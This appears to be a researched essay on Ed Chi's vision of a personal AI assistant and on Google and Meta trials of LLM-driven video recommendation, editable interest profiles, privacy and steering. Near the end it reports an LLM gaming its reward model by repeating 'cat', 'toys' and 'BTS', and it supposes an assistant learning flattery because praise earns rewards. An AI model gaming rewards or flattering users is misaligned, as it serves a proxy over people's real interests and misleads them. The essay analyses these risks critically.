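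Even a perfect record of behaviour may not reveal a person's goal. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone researching a move to another city, who might want a stable home for a growing family or might want to leave a community where they no longer belong. The 2023 definition of a journey includes goals, but the algorithm groups items by subject and can't tell these two goals apart. Sapkota and colleagues' system, Tempo, infers long-term goals from screenshots and lets people rewrite those goals. In a one-week trial, 14 participants rated the accuracy of its goals at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3.

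### Does editing a profile change the recommendations?

Correcting a profile helps only if the recommender responds to the correction as intended. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding requests for more or less of a subject to written profiles of users' film tastes. They used a version of AUC to measure how far films on that subject moved in the ranking. When an LLM scored each film, the rankings moved slightly in the requested direction. AUC rose by 0.048 after requests for more and fell by 0.027 after requests for less.

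A second method ranked films by how closely their descriptions matched the profile text. It responded well to requests for more, but requests for less raised AUC by 0.047, so people would have seen more of what they had asked to avoid. This is probably because "does not want to see mystery movies" still mentions mysteries, which makes the profile more similar to descriptions of mystery films. Any system that turns a readable profile directly into a search could have the same problem.

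Meta's system avoids this by storing removals as separate instructions that override anything it infers later. It also has components dedicated to acting on additions. On the day people added new interests, the average user received a matching video for about 80% of them. In a randomised test, switching off these components reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues report that users liked 11.55% of recommended videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But users also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. A recommender that learned mainly from viewing time could therefore underestimate people's interest in the subjects they had asked for.

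## Chi's vision of a personal assistant and the evidence from live products

In his talks, Chi describes an assistant that holds a conversation, adapts to its user and uses recommender systems when needed. The live trials in papers he co-authored support the narrower claim that an LLM can suggest topics to a conventional video recommender, and that people then watch slightly more.

### What Chi has said since 2023

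On 7 August 2023, Chi spoke at *Foundations and Applications in Large-scale AI Models*, a workshop he co-chaired at the data-mining conference KDD, according to the workshop's programme. On 15 September he gave a talk in Taiwan called "The LLM Revolution". In the abstract, published by Taiwan AI Academy, he writes that chatbots can converse on so many topics that they can "eventually learn and adapt to the user's individual preferences", but he doesn't explain how.

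The other is more concrete. LLMs can call search and recommendation engines and summarise the results, which would make them assistants. Someone learning the ukulele might ask for an easy song. The LLM would turn the request into a query, a recommender would return some videos, and the LLM would explain which to try first. This keeps collaborative filtering in place, which makes sense given the results of the rating study four months earlier.

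Christakopoulou connected interest journeys to assistants more directly that year. She founded and led Project ALLY, a Google Brain effort to build "assistive recommendation". In the summary of her talk, in The AI Conference's *Konstantina Christakopoulou*, she proposes that LLMs identify people's journeys and then help plan recommendations to support them. Similarly, in the journeys paper, she and her colleagues wanted an LLM to reason about someone's interests as a human would if asked for a recommendation. This could help an assistant interpret "what should I buy next?" by drawing on the person's existing journey, such as designing a hydroponic system for a small flat.

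Chi described his vision most fully in a lecture in Taipei on 11 September 2025. The abstract, in Academia Sinica's *The Future of Personalized Universal Assistant*, covers three trends in only a line each.

The first is a move to a single large model that can reason and can understand images, video and audio as well as text. Google's best-known example is Project Astra, which the company described at its 2025 developer conference as research into a universal assistant that understands the world around its user. In *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, Google also says it wants to turn its Gemini 2.5 Pro model into a "world model" that can make plans and imagine new experiences. Chi is less specific in his abstract. He asks how such models will change the way people build recommenders and similar tools, and promises only "some initial light" on the question.

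The second trend is research on "personalization and user alignment". Alignment usually means getting a model to act as people intend. For a single user, that could mean learning what they respond to or what they would want on reflection. These differ when someone watches more celebrity gossip than they would like. Chi doesn't say in the abstract which he means.

The third is combining System 1 and System 2 in one assistant. These are psychologists' terms, made popular by Daniel Kahneman, for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Chi doesn't say how he would combine them, but three of his Google DeepMind colleagues had already proposed one way. In *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024), a fast "Talker" handles the conversation while a slower "Reasoner" plans, uses tools and updates the system's record of the situation. Their example is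 a sleep coach. If a user mentions starting night shifts, the Talker could reply at once while the Reasoner works out a new sleep plan, but the Talker might give advice from the old plan in the meantime. Chi isn't an author of this paper, so it is only a guide to what he might have in mind.

Chi returned to the theme in July 2026, when he said that AI's next milestone was to move from System 1 towards System 2 and that the industry was entering an era of agents (Lee, 2026, *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*). His remarks put more weight on slow thinking than the 2025 abstract did. The change he described was already under way, since models such as OpenAI's o3 had been reasoning step by step for more than a year.

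Chi has a personal stake in this trend. He says on his home page that he started and oversaw Google's work on LLM reasoning and helped invent chain-of-thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering.

### Using an LLM to suggest new subjects

Between 2024 and 2026, Chi co-authored four papers reporting live trials of LLMs on video platforms with billions of users. Jianling Wang is first author of the first two discussed here, and Haoting Wang of the other two. The papers don't name the platforms, but many of the authors work at YouTube.

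The trials address a weakness of collaborative filtering, which learns from what people have watched and so tends to recommend more of the same. What people watch next then seems to confirm that the recommendations were right. The researchers hoped an LLM could use its general knowledge to suggest subjects that viewing records would not.

Running a large LLM every time someone opens an app would be too slow and expensive. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, avoided this by doing the LLM's work in advance:

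1. They sorted short videos into 761 clusters by subject and described each cluster with keywords.
2. They gave Google's Gemini Pro every possible pair of clusters, 761 × 761 = 579,121 in all, and asked what new cluster a viewer of both would watch next. This took a few hours, and they stored the answers in a table.
3. When someone opened the app, the system picked two videos from the person's last 30 days and looked up the answer for that pair of clusters.
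4. A conventional recommender then chose particular videos from the suggested cluster.

In one example, the two clusters are about buses and tropical fruit, and the new one is about sharks and other sea life. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 7,610 cases like this from real viewing histories, with ten cases for each cluster. When they chose the cases at random instead, the model suggested a few subjects far too often.

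This system showed people unfamiliar subjects more often than any of the existing recommenders it was compared with. Its videos also got better feedback than those from other systems designed to broaden people's interests. Total watch time and the number of people who watched for at least ten minutes both rose. The paper shows the size of these gains only in charts.

The LLM had very little information about each person. Its input was a pair of subjects, and its output for a given pair was the same no matter who had watched them. Most of the personalisation came from the conventional recommender in the last step.

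### Teaching the model what people like

Some of the LLM's suggestions had no sensible connection to what the person had watched. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They trained a second model to predict how well viewers would receive a suggestion, and rewarded the LLM for suggestions that scored highly.

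After 5,000 training steps, the share of answers in the required format had fallen from over 99% to 2%. The LLM had also learned which words earned high rewards and kept suggesting "cat", "toys" and the K-pop group "BTS".

The team then used two LLMs instead of trying to teach one model both jobs. The first LLM, left unchanged, produced five times as many suggestions, and the second picked the best ones. The second LLM learned from records of how groups of viewers had behaved. For example, people who watched videos about photography and dogs responded better to wildlife documentaries than to videos about boats.

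With this change, people played and finished more of the recommended videos and watched a wider range of subjects. The suggestions became slightly less novel but were still more novel than those of any other system on the platform. Google put the method into production.

The paper calls the second LLM an "alignment model", which suggests one possible meaning of "user alignment" in Chi's lecture. The model predicts how often viewers respond well to a video, as measured by their behaviour, not whether they were glad they watched it.

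### Letting the model see the videos

A third trial bears on Chi's idea of a single model that understands many kinds of media. In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave images from a video to Gemini 1.5 and trained it to name a related but different subject that viewers had enjoyed next. Images worked much better than text descriptions, but giving the model both worked worse than images alone, so adding another kind of information doesn't always help. A video's thumbnail was also more useful than a single frame from the video, probably because people choose thumbnails to represent the whole.

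The live version used four frames per video and had the model reason in steps. Over more than 30 days, it increased the number of people who spent over ten minutes a day on the platform. To limit costs, the team processed only the most popular videos, which made up 80% of what people were shown.

All three systems still relied on a conventional recommender to choose the videos. This design is closer to Chi's 2023 picture of an LLM working with recommendation engines than to his 2025 picture of one model that does everything. It also resembles his third trend, in which a slow model does the reasoning in advance and a fast one responds. But cost is enough to explain the design, so the trials are weak evidence for any theory about how an assistant should think.

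### A trial of written profiles

The 2026 trial by Wang and colleagues, who also ran the surveys on LLM-written names, is the most similar to the journeys study. The LLM received groups of videos from a long viewing history and wrote a profile in ordinary language. For each group, it named the existing interest and suggested three new ones.

The team needed a small model to do this cheaply for so many people. Without further training, Gemini Nano followed the instructions less than 0.1% of the time. After training on answers from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, it followed them 99% of the time, though its new suggestions were slightly less creative than the larger model's.

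When someone visits, the system uses their stored profile. If the profile is missing or out of date, the LLM writes a new one in the background for a later visit. The system then picks one existing interest and one new interest at random, and a conventional recommender finds videos for each.

The trial ran for more than 30 days. Watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both increases were statistically significant but very small. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half. A company would still care, because on a platform where people watch a billion hours a day, the same increase would add 400,000 hours a day. Large gains were unlikely because the trial compared the new system with a recommender that Google had spent years improving.

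Most of the increase came from casual users. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the LLM is better at working from little data and because casual users have fewer interests to cover. The first explanation fits the rating study's finding that LLMs need less data. In the trial of the alignment model, though, the variety of subjects people watched grew more among heavy users, perhaps because they had supplied more of the feedback it learned from.

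The results for new interests are harder to interpret. Videos chosen for new interests appeared 41% less often than videos chosen for existing ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the platform's ranking system, which makes the final selection, has trouble recognising good unfamiliar videos. That may be right, but people would also be more likely to watch these videos if the system showed only the most promising ones. Together, the two figures mean that new interests led to about a third fewer views than existing ones.

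It is also unclear how much the written profiles mattered. The control group had the normal recommender with nothing added, while the test group got suggestions based on interests picked at random from a long history. Wang and colleagues note that this random choice brings back old interests that the normal system neglects. A system that did this without an LLM might have produced some of the gain, but the trial didn't include one.

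The trial also did not test the 2023 sorting algorithm directly. The team used it to prepare the training data, because it led to better profiles than grouping videos by how they look and sound. But the live system used the look-and-sound method.

### From research to Google's products

Google's interest in a personal assistant predates Chi's talks. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said at a product launch in 2016 that the goal was "to build a personal Google for each and every user" (9to5Google, 2026). In 2025, the new head of the Gemini app, Josh Woodward, promised the "most personal, proactive, and powerful assistant". According to 9to5Google's *Google wants Gemini to be your 'personal, proactive, and powerful' assistant*, his plan started with Gemini remembering past chats, a feature paying users had had since February. Gemini would then draw on other Google services, including Gmail, Photos,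 Calendar, Search and YouTube.

Google announced a version of this in January 2026 under the name Personal Intelligence. It covers connected apps and past chats. Only paying users could use these features at that point, though Google planned to make them free. The assistant can pick up information that its user never mentions in conversation, such as an emailed purchase receipt.

Chi's known connection to these products is his work on Bard and Astra. Google has since brought work from Astra into Gemini Live, the app's mode for spoken conversation. Woodward presented the plan for personalisation, and Chi's similar vision is not enough evidence to credit him with Personal Intelligence.

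The journeys system had access only to what people did on one platform. An assistant with access to their email has a great advantage, because messages may reveal the goal behind an interest. But the live trials tested video recommendations, so they don't show how well an assistant uses email or whether people benefit.

### Privacy, wrong inferences and steering

The same access makes the privacy problem worse. Emails and photos can reveal far more than a list of videos, and they contain information about other people, who may not know that an assistant is using it.

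In the 2026 trial, Wang and colleagues trained the model only on histories from people who had consented, after removing sensitive videos. In the live system, a filter checks each new profile for unsafe or sensitive interests, and the system goes back to the person's previous profile if it finds any. These precautions make it less likely that a sensitive label will affect someone's recommendations, but they don't reduce how much the company knows about that person.

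More data can also produce new mistakes. A receipt for a fishing rod looks the same whether the buyer likes fishing or needed a present for an uncle. Meta's users rejected many inferred interests for much the same reason. On a video platform, such a mistake usually results in a video that nobody watches. It could do more harm with the newer assistants described in Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), which can act on a user's behalf.

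An obvious remedy is to let people correct the system's profile of them, but three years after the journeys study, Wang and colleagues still list this as future work. Their system does leave out videos that a person has reported as a bad experience, but this is much less precise than editing a profile.

Steering is harder to deal with because it is partly the purpose of these systems. The researchers want people to develop interests they don't yet have, and Wang and colleagues count it as a success that more users took up several lasting new topics. Many people would be pleased to discover a new hobby this way. But the live trials measured success by behaviour such as watch time, repeat visits and finished videos, which can also rise when people watch more than they want to. Wang and colleagues report that people who watched a video suggested by their profile came back more often afterwards,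 though this may only mean that keen users watch more of everything.

The failed experiment with reinforcement learning shows how this could go wrong in an assistant. The LLM learned to repeat a few words that reliably earned a reward, regardless of who was watching. If a conversational assistant learned from its users' reactions in the same way, it might learn that agreement and praise work just as reliably. Knowing a person well could make the flattery more convincing. Using a separate model to choose among suggestions stopped them from collapsing into cats and toys, but that model also learned from people's reactions, so it could still favour suggestions that please them in the moment.

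Chi doesn't discuss these dangers in the abstracts of his 2023 and 2025 talks, but he seems to have raised some of them in person. ChatTube's *Exploring the Revolution of Language Models*, an automated summary of a recording of his KDD talk, lists safety, fairness and privacy among the challenges he covered near the end. A machine-written summary is poor evidence of exactly what he said, and this one doesn't indicate how he would stop a personal assistant from flattering or steering its user.
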